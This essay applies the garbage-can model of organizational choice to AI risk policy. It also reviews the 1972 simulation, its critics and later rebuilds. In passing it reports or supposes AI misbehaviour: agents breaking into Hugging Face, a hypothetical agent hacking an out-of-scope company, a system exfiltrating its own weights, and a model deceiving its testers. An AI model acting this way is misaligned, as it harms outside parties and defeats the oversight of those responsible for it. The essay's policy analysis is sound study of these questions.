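# The garbage-can model of organizational choice applied to AI risk policy

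## The model and the question it raises for AI policy

The garbage-can model of organizational choice is a theory of how organizations reach decisions when their goals are unclear, their members only partly understand the methods they use, and participants keep changing. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, based it largely on seven studies of universities. On their account, problems, solutions, people and occasions for decision move through an organization more or less independently, and timing strongly influences which of them meet. The name compares an occasion for decision, such as a meeting or a budget round, to a bin into which people drop whatever problems and solutions they have.

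The model wasn't developed with AI in mind, but it raises a question that governments now face. The European Union has rules on AI model testing, incident reporting and security, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills on all three. If evidence emerges of misalignment, meaning that an AI system has pursued aims or used means that its developers and users did not intend, what will determine which of these measures officials apply? They may choose the one that addresses the cause of the behavior, or one that was already law or already drafted and sponsored.

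No published work appears to apply the model to misalignment, or to AI risk policy more generally. The closest work is on AI inside firms. *AI in the Garbage Cans* (Joshi and Chakraborty, 2025) combined a qualitative study of three large banks with a computational model in the garbage-can tradition to show how data scientists shape the decisions of domain experts. Extending this work to governments and misaligned systems is an inference, and the examples from AI policy below illustrate the model without confirming it. Cohen, March and Olsen, who invented the model, gave *“A Garbage Can Model” At Forty* (2012) the subtitle "A Solution that Still Attracts Problems". The subtitle suggests a reason for caution, since a theory about people who carry favorite answers to new questions can itself become a favorite answer, including to new questions about AI policy.

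### Organized anarchies

Cohen and colleagues called the setting of their model an organized anarchy, meaning an organization or a single decision situation with problematic preferences, unclear technology and fluid participation.

An organization has problematic preferences when nobody can state a consistent ranking of what it wants. Such an organization discovers its preferences through action more often than it acts on preferences it already has. The AI agenda of the US Congress at the end of 2026 partly fits this description. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data centers, AI safety, cybersecurity, lost jobs and civil rights among the public concerns facing lawmakers, and finds support in both parties for ideas that range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. There is no agreed order of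 importance among these concerns and ideas.

In the second property, "technology" means an organization's way of getting results, whether or not it involves machines. Where the technology is unclear, members do not understand how their procedures produce results, so they rely on trial and error and on lessons from past accidents. AI safety fits this description fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls alignment an open scientific problem. It also finds too little evidence to determine whether and how AI systems' present tendencies would grow into a loss of control, in which people could no longer regain command of a system or could do so only at extreme cost. A regulator who orders a safety measure under these conditions cannot be sure how, or whether, it will make AI safer.

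Participation is fluid when people vary in how much time they give to a subject and the set of decision makers changes from one choice to the next. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. That result changed who will run the committees. But the roundup also cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Committees that defend their jurisdictions give Congress more structure than the word "anarchy" suggests.

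### The four streams

In the 1972 paper, problems are the concerns of people inside and outside the organization, such as family, careers, the distribution of money and status, and the crises of mankind as the mass media interpret them. In AI policy, a problem may arise from a single event. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing AI systems to be added to the FRONTIER Act, a bill then awaiting committee action (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

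A solution is an answer that somebody already has. The paper's example is the computer, which it calls "an answer actively looking for a question" rather than just something a firm discovers when it has trouble managing its payroll. The people who make or sell a solution do the looking, because they have reason to find a use for it.

A draft law can be a solution in the same sense. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. It would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. A week later, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports, Gottheimer was arguing for mandatory reviews while Congress considered protections for critical infrastructure. The bill fits that problem fairly well, since the reviews would cover cyber capabilities. The garbage-can model becomes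 interesting when the same bill is then offered as the solution to a different problem.

Cohen and colleagues observed that participants who join one decision leave another. Attendance at any decision therefore depends on what else competes for participants' time. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that also deals with the energy costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. Senate staff who worked on that bill had fewer hours for the safety of AI models, regardless of the merits of either subject.

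Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect an organization to produce a decision. The paper's examples are signing a contract, hiring or firing an employee, spending money, and allocating a responsibility. Many of these occasions recur on a set schedule. The year-end defense bill, for example, comes before Congress whether or not anyone has an AI problem to add, which makes it attractive to members who have an AI proposal and no other bill to attach it to. Lau and colleagues describe a push in November 2026 to add stricter export controls on AI chips to this bill.

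The textbook account of a decision follows a fixed order. A problem or an occasion for choice leads people to generate alternatives, examine the consequences of each, evaluate those consequences against their objectives, and choose. An agency that worked this way and learned that a model had deceived its testers would first ask why, then list measures that might help, and then compare them. Cohen and colleagues thought this sequence often described real decisions poorly. In their model, a decision is the outcome of several relatively independent streams. People in organizations often do not know what the question is until they know the answer, so the order can reverse. For example, an agency that already ran an incident database might treat the deception first as an incident to report.

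The paper, which also turned these ideas into a computer simulation, limits their scope in a way that later users do not always remember. The three properties of organized anarchy appear in any organization, but only in part and only some of the time. They are most conspicuous in public, educational and illegitimate organizations. A theory of organized anarchy therefore describes some of what almost any organization does, but not all of it. A single AI bill that existed before the problem it is meant to solve proves very little, because every legislature will produce some bills like that. The model is useful for AI policy only if such bills are common and their timing explains them better than their substance does.

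### Misalignment, misuse and accident

Whether an instrument suits an event depends on the kind of event, and AI makes this unusually hard to judge. The simplest case is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm against its developer's wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure.

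An accident is harm that nobody intended and that the AI system did not know it would cause. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage.

Misalignment differs from both because the system itself pursues the wrong aim or uses means that nobody approved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small laboratory case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. No user had told it to do so, and it could still navigate. Its trainers wanted it to collect the coin, but it had learned to go to the coin's usual location.

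The line between misalignment and accident is less clear than these examples suggest. Shah and colleagues reserve the word misalignment for harm that a system causes knowingly, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias left over from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires only a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. By that standard, an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack him was misaligned simply because nobody had intended such outputs. A regulator who adopted Shah and colleagues' definition would have to find out what the chatbot in some sense knew, and would probably count fewer cases of misalignment.

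One event can therefore support all three readings. Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers of a company outside the exercise during a security exercise. An investigator may find misuse if an outsider planted instructions that turned the agent against its operators. She may find an accident if the operators set up the exercise badly and the agent could not tell a real company from a simulated one. She may find misalignment if the agent had the information that the target was out of bounds and continued because the break-in helped it complete its task. The damage, and perhaps the network logs, would be the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, the investigator needs the agent's instructions, the information available to it and some evidence of why it acted.

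Shah and colleagues say that their categories are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. They drew the categories with remedies in mind, since measures against a hostile user differ a good deal from measures against a hostile system. The label on an event therefore affects the choice of remedy. Under the garbage-can model, the available remedy may also affect the label, as officials who have security rules ready may be quicker to see a security failure. This is a conjecture, but the record of a real case could support or contradict it.

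Mislabeling a problem can cause harm as well as waste effort. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by people, though they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. If they are right, a government could respond correctly to misalignment in a way that increases the risk of misuse.

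### Three instruments in one article

The EU's AI Act puts three common policy instruments next to each other. The AI Act's *Article 55* covers providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a risk that arises from the most powerful capabilities and is large enough to affect the EU market as a whole. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, the date given in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Paragraph 1 includes these:

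- A red-teaming mandate requires someone to probe a model as an adversary would. Point (a) obliges providers to evaluate their models by standardized protocols, and to conduct and document adversarial testing in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks.
- An incident-reporting duty requires developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Point (c) obliges providers to track and document serious incidents and to report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
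- Cyber controls require developers to secure their systems. Point (d) obliges providers to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Each has a counterpart among the American bills of late 2026. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, as MeriTalk reports. A Senate bill would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST, a federal standards agency, develop voluntary standards against "distillation attacks", in which outsiders extract valuable capabilities from an advanced model. MeriTalk's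 *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes the bill's purpose as protection from foreign exploitation.

Several of these texts appear to be aimed at human adversaries. The NSA reviews would look for capabilities that a hostile person could exploit, and the standards against distillation would keep outsiders away from the model. Neither is meant to find out how a model behaves when no one is misusing it. But a test for one danger can reveal another, so the wording alone does not show how well a measure would work against misalignment.

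Article 55(1)(b) also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources. It names no particular tool, and because it mentions sources, it comes closest of the duties in Article 55(1) to requiring providers to deal with causes. On AI agents, the European Commission points out that providers' risk management must already take account of a model's autonomous capabilities, and it calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage".

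A provider has to meet all of these duties at once, so the EU legislator did not have to choose among them. Officials choose later, when they decide which duty to enforce or strengthen in response to a particular event, whereas members of Congress choose earlier, when they decide which bill to put forward.

### Two claims

Attachment here means presenting a policy instrument as the answer to a given problem or event. The claim about attachment is that when new evidence of misalignment appears, policymakers turn to instruments that already exist in law or in draft. The claim would be false if governments mostly devised new kinds of measures in response, or mostly did nothing.

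An instrument fits to the degree that it would detect the behavior in question, inform people who can act on it, reach the system concerned and change the cause. The claim about fit is that policymakers attach existing instruments whether or not they fit. That claim would be false if officials regularly passed over an available instrument because it fit the case poorly, or rewrote it until it fit. Subramanyam's request shows why the claims about attachment and fit need separate tests. He attached a pending bill to a new event, which supports the claim about attachment. But he also asked to change the bill so that it would deal with that event, which is evidence against the claim about fit.

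Attachment alone would be weak support for the garbage-can model, since new laws take time to write and pass and a careful government would also begin with the ones it has. The model differs from ordinary prudence only in its claim about fit, and the 1972 paper is more moderate on this than its reputation suggests. Cohen and colleagues wrote that content, relevance and competence partly control how problems, choices and decision makers are matched in universities, but that the matching is also quite sensitive to timing, the other choices open at the moment and the overall load on the system. Stated fairly, the claim is that fit counts for less than timing and availability, and showing this takes evidence about particular cases.

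## How the 1972 simulation works and what it found

Cohen and colleagues wrote their account of organizations as a Fortran program to find out what would follow from it, and printed the code as an appendix to their paper. The program contains no data from real organizations. It sends problems, participants and choice opportunities through a series of time periods under a few simple rules, and records which problems the simulated organization solves. The results follow from those rules, so they apply to a legislature or an agency only to the extent that people there behave similarly.

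### Energy and solutions

Each run lasts 20 periods, and ten participants are present throughout. In each of the first ten periods, one choice opportunity (a "choice") opens and two problems arrive, for a total of ten choices and 20 problems. The participants have the last ten periods to deal with whatever remains. Cohen and colleagues drew two random arrival orders for the choices and two for the problems.

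The simulation measures effort and difficulty in units of energy. The participants together supply 5.5 units per period. The program multiplies this by a solution coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how readily the organization can find solutions at the time. The coefficient is 0.6 in all the published results, which turns 5.5 units into 3.3 units of effective energy. Cohen and colleagues also tried a coefficient that fell from 1 to 0.1 and recovered before settling at 0.6. They tested only one combination of arrival orders this way, and the results agreed with their conclusions.

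The simulation represents the stream of solutions only with this coefficient. The verbal theory includes particular solutions, such as a computer whose sellers look for a use for it. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, point out that a constant coefficient amounts to a single solution that the organization uses for every decision. The program attaches problems to choices, but it has no policy instruments that could be attached to problems or fit some better than others. It can therefore show how an organization might make many decisions and solve few problems, but not that officials working on AI policy reach for the measures they already have.

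### The three rules

The rule for adding energy determines when the organization makes a choice. A choice requires as much effective energy as all the problems attached to it require together, and the organization makes the choice once participants have spent that much on it. In the published runs every problem needs the same amount of energy, so the condition is:

n × r ≤ s × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ)

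Here n is the number of problems currently attached to the choice, r is the energy each problem needs, and s is the solution coefficient. The terms e₁ to eₜ are the energy participants have brought to the choice in each period since it opened. When the condition holds, the program closes the choice and counts every problem still attached to it as solved. Problems at the same choice are solved together or not at all, so if three problems share a choice and participants have brought enough energy for only two, none of the three is solved.

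A problem that leaves a choice takes its energy requirement with it, but participants who leave do not take back the energy they have already spent there, according to the notes to Modeling Commons' *Garbage can model NL 6.04*, a reconstruction that readers can run. A choice can therefore become easy to make simply because its problems have gone elsewhere.

In each period, the energy allocation rule assigns each participant to the one choice that had the smallest energy deficit at the end of the previous period. The deficit is the energy required minus the effective energy already spent. Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, call this rule myopic because it ignores the future and what other participants intend to do. They also had groups of four people play a smaller version of the model, with eight choices and 16 problems. The most common strategy was consistent with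 the rule, although people varied more than the simulated participants do. This is some support for the rule, but the players shared a single goal, which members of a legislature rarely do.

The rule for allocating problems is nearly the same. In each period the program attaches a problem to at most one open choice, the one closest to a decision. If the problem is already attached elsewhere, the program adds the problem's requirement to the deficit of any choice it might move to. Problems in the simulation move by a rule of their own, whereas in real organizations people move them. A legislator who wants Congress to act on a concern will often look for the bill that is closest to passing, but she also considers things the program leaves out, such as whether the bill has anything to do with her concern.

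### Structure and load

The access structure determines which choices each problem can reach. Under unsegmented access, every problem can reach every choice. Hierarchical access ranks problems and choices by importance. Problems 1 and 2 can reach all ten choices, problems 3 and 4 can reach all except choice 1, and so on down to problems 19 and 20, which can reach only choice 10. Under specialized access, each problem can reach only one choice, and each choice can be reached by only two problems.

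The decision structure applies the same three patterns to participants. In the unsegmented version, any participant can join any choice. In the hierarchical version, participant 1 can join every choice and is the only one who can join choice 1, while participant 10 can join only choice 10. In the specialized version, each participant can join only one choice, which no one else can join.

A legislature would have unsegmented access if members could attach any subject to any bill, and strict committee jurisdictions would make access more specialized. Cohen and colleagues expected real organizations to mix these patterns. They chose the pure cases because these are familiar ways of organizing work.

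The simulation also varies how much energy each participant has. Either all ten have 0.55 units per period, or their energy ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 units, with the most important participants having either the least or the most. The total is 5.5 units per period in every case.

Net energy load is the energy needed to solve all the problems minus the effective energy available. Over a whole run, the participants supply 20 × 5.5 × 0.6 = 66 units of effective energy. Under light load, the 20 problems need 1.1 units each, or 22 in total, so the net load is −44. Under moderate load, they need 2.2 each, or 44 in total, and the net load is −22. Under heavy load, they need 3.3 each, or 66 in total, and the net load is zero. Even the most heavily loaded organization therefore has enough energy to solve every problem if it wastes none, so any problems left unsolved result from where and when the participants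 spent their energy.

Cohen and colleagues simulated 81 types of organization, one for each combination of three loads, three access structures, three decision structures and three distributions of energy. They ran each type under all four combinations of arrival orders, for a total of 324 runs.

### A worked example

The following illustrative example is not one of the published runs. Both structures are unsegmented, the load is heavy, and all participants have equal energy. Suppose four problems are attached to one choice and together need 4 × 3.3 = 13.2 units of energy. All ten participants work on the choice for one period and supply 10 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 3.3 units, which leaves a deficit of 9.9. If nothing else happened, they would finish in three more periods and solve all four problems at once.

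In the next period, though, a new choice opens. The program gives every new choice a starting requirement of 1.1, before any problem is attached to it. For each of the four problems, the program compares the old deficit of 9.9 with the 4.4 that the new choice would require if that problem moved there (the problem's own 3.3 plus the starting 1.1). Since 4.4 is smaller, the problem moves. The program makes this comparison separately for each problem, without counting the other three that are about to move as well.

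The participants follow for a similar reason. Each would contribute 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 units to the new choice, so the program compares 9.9 with 1.1 − 0.33 = 0.77 and moves all ten.

The old choice now has no problems, so it needs 0 units, but it still has the 3.3 units that participants put into it. Because 3.3 exceeds 0, the program records a decision, although nobody is working on that choice any more and the organization has solved nothing. The new choice has four problems that need 13.2 units and has received 3.3. Its deficit is 9.9, the same as the old choice's one period earlier. If another choice opens, the same thing will happen again.

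Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, criticize this group movement, arguing that agents moving in lockstep are contrary to the spirit of the theory. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, also found that participants moved together when the structure was unsegmented, but that timing shaped decisions when it was hierarchical.

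### Resolution, oversight and flight

The old choice in the example ended in a decision by flight. The problems attached to it moved to a more attractive choice, which made the decision possible. Suppose members of Congress hold up a routine spending bill because they want it to settle who is liable for the actions of AI agents. When a larger bill comes along, they move the liability dispute to that bill, and the spending bill passes with the question of liability still unresolved.

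In a decision by oversight, participants make the choice before any problem attaches to it. A committee might renew the budget of an agency that tests AI models before anyone has asked whether its tests can detect misalignment. The renewal may still be sensible, because oversight means only that the committee did not deal with a problem when it decided.

A decision by resolution is the familiar kind, in which participants work on a choice until they have solved the problems attached to it. Cohen and colleagues also count mixed cases as resolution, in which some problems leave and the participants solve the rest. They acknowledge that their figures therefore slightly exaggerate how common resolution is.

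### How often the organization solved its problems

On average, the organizations failed to make only 1.0 of their ten choices, but they left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of choices resolved problems. The share varied a good deal with load and access structure:

| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
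| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Specialized access does best because each problem can attach to only one choice and can't leave it. Participants have to solve the problem before they can make that choice. This rules out flight, so the remaining 42% of decisions are made by oversight, before the choice's problems arrive. With unsegmented access, problems can always move to another choice, and only 26% of choices resolve any.

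Cohen and colleagues noticed that participants and problems tend to follow each other from choice to choice. They expected people in such an organization to feel that they were always working on the same problems in slightly different settings, mostly without results. An extreme case was the organization with unsegmented access and a specialized decision structure. It made almost every decision put before it, used little of its participants' energy, and behaved quite consistently as the load changed. But it solved almost no problems, so the number of decisions it made would give a misleading impression of success.

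### The effect of load

Most outcomes worsened as the load increased. Cohen and colleagues measured decision difficulty by the total number of periods that choices stayed open, which averaged 19.5 under light load, 32.9 under moderate load and 46.1 under heavy load. Participants also switched between choices more often as the load increased.

The share of decisions made by flight or oversight rose from 45% under light load to 70% under moderate load, then fell to 64% under heavy load. Cohen and colleagues wrote that load "generally" increases flight and oversight, which is true from light to moderate load but not from moderate to heavy. The table above shows that the reversal comes from unsegmented access, where resolution drops from 38% to 4% under moderate load and then recovers to 35% under heavy load. Under hierarchical and specialized access, resolution falls with each increase in load.

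The paper does not explain this recovery, but the printed program suggests a cause. When both structures are unsegmented and load is moderate, the two problems that arrive in the first period need 4.4 units. The participants supply 3.3, which leaves a deficit of 1.1. That equals the starting requirement of the next choice, so the next two problems could go to either. If they join the old choice, it has four problems and, because the participants have gone to the new choice, a deficit of 8.8 − 3.3 = 5.5. A problem that moves to the third choice faces a deficit of only 2.2 + 1.1 = 3.3. All four problems therefore leave, the new arrivals join them, and from then on all the problems move together to each new choice as it opens. By period 10 all 20 problems are at the last choice. They need 44 units, but the participants can supply only 36.3 in the 11 periods that remain, counting period 10.

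This account matches the figures Cohen and colleagues published for an organization of this type, in which important people had more energy. None of the organization's decisions resolved a problem. Its problems spent a combined 310 periods attached to choices, which matches the account's total of 110 for the first ten periods (2 + 4 + … + 20) plus 200 for the rest (10 × 20). Its participants switched choices 90 times, or nine times each.

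Under heavy load, however, the first two problems stay where they are. They need 6.6 units and have a deficit of 3.3 after one period, which is less than the 4.4 that moving would require. The next two problems go to the next choice, so each choice ends up with its own pair. Once new choices stop opening, participants can go back and finish a pair with one more period of work. Heavier problems are therefore more solvable, because their size keeps them from moving.

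The recovery at heavy load thus probably results from the particular numbers in the program, and it is not good evidence that an overloaded agency solves more problems than a moderately busy one. Smarzhevskiy, who rebuilt the original program in a spreadsheet, found that its behavior was unstable under heavy load when both structures were unsegmented. One possible reason is that a pair of heavy problems needs exactly what the participants supply in two periods, so a rounding error could decide whether the program counts them as solved. The broader finding, that organizations solve fewer problems when they have more to do, is better supported because it holds at each step up in load under the other two access structures.

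### Problems in dispute and problems in waiting

An unsolved problem is either attached to a choice, where people are arguing about it or at least have it in front of them, or known to the organization but attached to no choice. Cohen and colleagues called the total time that problems spend attached to choices "problem activity" and treated it as a rough measure of potential conflict. "Problem latency" is the total time that problems are known but unattached. If officials knew that a model had deceived its testers but had no bill, hearing or rule in which to address it, the deception would be a latent problem.

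A good structure would presumably solve problems quickly, keeping both activity and latency low. In the simulation, reducing one usually increased the other. Three of the published organizations show this clearly because they all have a moderate load and equal energy, and differ in only one structure from one row of the table to the next. Decision time is the total number of periods that choices stayed open.

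| Access structure | Decision structure | Problem activity | Problem latency | Decision time | Choices that resolve problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Hierarchical | 200 | 30 | 28 | 31% |
| Specialized | Hierarchical | 78 | 151 | 39 | 62% |
| Specialized | Specialized | 158 | 127 | 83 | 54% |

Changing from hierarchical to specialized access cut problem activity by more than half and doubled the share of choices that resolved problems. But latency rose fivefold, because a problem with access to only one choice has to wait until that choice opens, or until the end of the run if the participants have already made it. Changing from a hierarchical to a specialized decision structure lowered latency a little, doubled problem activity, and made decisions take more than twice as long, because each choice then depended on one person's energy.

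An organization whose rules of access give every problem its own place will solve more of the problems that reach that place in time, and will have fewer open disputes. It will also leave more problems unattended, which may look like calm from the outside. A new kind of AI behavior that belongs to no committee or agency could easily go unattended, although the simulation doesn't include problems that have no place at all.

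Cohen and colleagues' figures show that an organization with a light load and both structures unsegmented had no problem activity, no latency and a resolution rate of 100%. Two light problems need 2.2 units of energy and the participants supply 3.3, so they solve each pair in the period it arrives. This result is an exception to the researchers' statement that they never observed a structure that kept both activity and latency low.

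The effects of structure also depend on how its parts combine. Segmented access generally slowed decisions, but specialized access with an unsegmented decision structure produced quick ones. Organization size may also matter. In *Analysis of Organizational Decision-Making from Cost-Time Performance Perspectives*, Ando and Tsurusaki (2025) rebuilt the model with changes meant to answer its critics and found that structure made small organizations more efficient. In large organizations whose decision makers had a wide range of responsibilities, structure reduced efficiency further.

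### Important choices and important problems

Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. In organizations with a hierarchy of access or decisions, flight or oversight accounted for 86% of the important choices that opened early and 65% of those that opened late. For less important choices, the figures were 54% and 60%. Cohen and colleagues connected this to how important choices in complex organizations often appear to "just happen".

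Part of the result probably comes from how the program defines importance. Under hierarchical access, only problems 1 and 2 can reach the most important choice, and both can also go to any of the other nine. The most important choice therefore often has no problems attached, and participants can make it by oversight. The least important choice is open to all 20 problems. A major AI bill in Congress is important in a different sense: it affects many people, so members try to attach many problems to it. Applying the finding to such a bill would require further argument.

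Even so, the result does not depend on the details of the 1972 code. Fioretti and Lomi built a version in which participants, problems, solutions and opportunities move independently and at random, and also found that participants were least likely to solve problems at the most important opportunities. Their version kept the hierarchy of access, so it does not rule out the explanation above.

Two related findings did not appear in their version. Cohen and colleagues reported that organizations were more likely to solve important problems than unimportant ones, and that the choices they failed to make were mainly the most and least important ones. The original evidence for the claim about problems was already weak. Under hierarchical access, organizations solved 46% of the important problems that arrived early, 48% of the unimportant early ones, and 44% of the important late ones. The rate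 was much lower only for problems that were both unimportant and late, at 25%.

### Universities in good and bad times

Cohen and colleagues applied the simulation to American universities facing a loss of money. They assigned a load and a set of structures to each of four types of school, then changed these to represent a shortage of resources. In the simulated large, rich universities, the share of decisions that resolved problems fell from 68% to 21% as the shortage began and recovered to 65% as it continued.

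The recovery came from assumptions about how load and structure would adjust, and did not require better leadership. So Cohen and colleagues predicted, with some irony, that magazines in the following decade would run articles on how a new president had brought "peace" and "progress" to a large, rich university. They admitted that the exercise depended on many assumptions and claimed only "some face validity" for it. They did not compare the figures with records of decisions at actual universities, so the exercise shows how someone might use the model but provides little evidence that the model is right.

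### The verdict in the paper

Cohen and colleagues concluded that the garbage-can process "does not resolve problems well". They thought it was inappropriate to judge the process by the standards of rational choice, under which it looks like a malfunction, because it occurs when the conditions for rational choice are missing. An organization without those conditions can't simply decide to follow the textbook sequence, but it still has to make decisions. In the simulation, such an organization makes nine of its ten choices and solves a little over a third of its problems. Cohen and colleagues regarded this as a partial answer to how organizations survive when they do not know what they are doing.

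## What the model's critics showed and what survives

In 2001, Bendor and colleagues complained in the *American Political Science Review* that nobody had systematically assessed the theory, although scholars had been citing the 1972 paper for almost thirty years. They argued that the verbal theory gives researchers too little to build on and that the computer program is incompatible with it. They also found that many of these faults were worse in March and Olsen's later work, which shaped a branch of the "new institutionalism", an approach that explains politics largely by the rules and routines of institutions. They thought the theory needed a fundamental overhaul, but they did not want to abandon it.

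### A theory that excludes too little

A theory is hard to test if its supporters can explain every outcome. Suppose an AI model deceives its testers, and a senator has a bill that was drafted a year earlier. If Congress passes the bill and it has little to do with deception, a supporter of the garbage-can theory can say that the two were linked because of timing. If the bill passes and suits the problem, the supporter can reply that Cohen and colleagues always gave relevance some influence. If Congress passes nothing, the supporter can say that the problem and the bill were never considered together.

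Knudsen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the model, make a similar criticism. They point out that the verbal theory is compatible with a very broad range of assumptions about behavior, which limits what it can predict. They compare the debate to a Rorschach test, in which both critics and supporters saw what they wanted to find.

Two of the critics later tried to build more testable models. Bendor and Shotts (2012), in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, constructed three in which chance plays a part and people have limited rationality. Behavior in these models can be chaotic in the short run, but the models still yield predictions, which depend on how much people's preferences conflict, how they distribute their attention and how prone they are to error. In one model, patterns of timing emerged without the researchers imposing them, but only when people's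 preferences also supplied some order. If that holds more widely, timing alone cannot explain a government's choice of AI measures. When a committee chair waits for a good moment to propose a testing law, for example, the explanation has to include her wish for the law as well as the timing.

### Problems and people that move together

When Bendor and colleagues reran the 1972 program, they found the lockstep movement shown in the worked example above. Fioretti and Lomi agreed that this was a serious problem and wrote that it makes the program behave as if it contained one agent rather than many.

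Lockstep movement also distorts decision by flight. In the verbal theory, one hard problem may leave a choice, and the participants then solve the problems that remain. If all the problems leave together, every decision by flight is made with no problems left to solve.

The criticism is strongest for the unsegmented organizations that Cohen and colleagues simulated, where everyone has the same options, follows the same rule and so moves together. Knudsen and colleagues gave problems hierarchical access in their experiment partly to avoid this mass movement, and in their reconstruction of the program 60% of choices still solved nothing. Even with specialized access, which rules out such movement, 42% of choices in the 1972 program solved nothing. Lockstep movement therefore can't be the whole reason so many decisions solve no problem. But unsegmented organizations most resemble an organized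 anarchy, so they are the cases that matter most to the theory.

Defenders of the model have conceded part of this. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) quotes the organization theorist John Padgett, who called the herding a "nonessential design feature" that did not contradict the verbal theory. He also acknowledged that it drove a number of the original results.

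### Olsen's reply

Olsen (2001) replied in the same journal with *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*. He called the critics' rescue plan "alien to the spirit" of the original work and accused them of a narrow view of what makes political science valuable. He thought they were closer to "unproductive tribal warfare" than to recent attempts at dialogue between different approaches.

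According to Fioretti and Lomi, Olsen also defended the program, arguing that he and his coauthors had chosen its design because it conveys how members of an organization repeatedly face the same problems without solving them. This defense is weak because the 1972 paper presents that experience as something the simulation revealed. If the programmers built it in, running the program provides no evidence for it, an objection Fioretti and Lomi also raise.

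Healy's *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review* quotes a better defense by the sociologist John Meyer. Meyer thought the core of the 1972 paper was its imagery of "decoupling", the loose connection between an organization's policies and what it does in practice. He argued that the simulation merely illustrated this imagery, and that the critics attacked the simulation because they could not effectively attack the imagery.

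Meyer is right that a faulty program does not refute a verbal theory. But if the simulation was only an illustration, supporters can no longer cite its percentages as results. His defense also does not answer the charge of looseness. Meyer says research strongly supports decoupling, but decoupling is a gap between policy and practice, which is different from a solution in search of a problem. A government could fail to enforce many of its AI laws even if it wrote each of them for the right problem.

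### A program without solutions

For AI policy, the program's most important fault is that it has no separate solutions, only the solution coefficient, which has no sponsor and suits every problem equally well. Fioretti and Lomi observe that varying the coefficient over time only replaces one universal solution with another.

To show that people look for problems to which they can apply solutions they already have, a program would need several solutions that existed before the problems arrived, and advocates who carried them from one problem to the next. It would also need a measure of how well each solution suited each problem, so that a researcher could check whether bad matches were as common as good ones.

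Without these additions, only the verbal theory and its underlying studies of universities support the idea that officials will apply an existing AI bill or testing program to the next case of misalignment.

### A rebuild with separate solutions

Fioretti and Lomi tried to write a program that matched the verbal theory. In their version, participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems all wander at random over a grid whose opposite edges connect. Each participant has a level of ability, each problem a level of difficulty and each solution a level of efficiency. What happens on a square depends on what is there:

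- If a participant, an opportunity and a solution meet without a problem, the participant makes a decision by oversight.
- If a problem is there too, the program multiplies the participants' ability by the efficiency of the solution. If the result is large enough for the problem's difficulty, they make a decision by resolution.
- If it is not large enough, the decision process is stuck until another opportunity carries a problem away. This is a flight, and in this version it does not count as a decision. Most flights did not lead directly to any decision.

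The standard set-up had 100 participants, 200 opportunities, 100 solutions and 400 problems. Opportunities and problems entered during the first 100 of 200 steps, opportunities left once participants had used them for a decision, and problems left once participants had solved them. Every participant had an ability of 1, every solution an efficiency of 1 and every problem a difficulty of 1.5, so a problem required at least two participants. Fioretti and Lomi averaged their results over 100 runs and compared them with eight conclusions from the 1972 paper:

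| Conclusion of the 1972 paper | Does the rebuild support it? |
|---|---|
| Most decisions solve no problem | Yes |
| An organization performs worse when its problems are harder | Yes |
| Some problems stay unsolved for a long time under any structure | Yes |
| Participants keep meeting the same problems | Yes |
| The most important choices are the least likely to solve problems | Yes |
| The choices left unmade are mostly the most and least important ones | No |
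| Important problems are solved first | No |
| The effects of hierarchy and specialization cannot be separated from each other | No |

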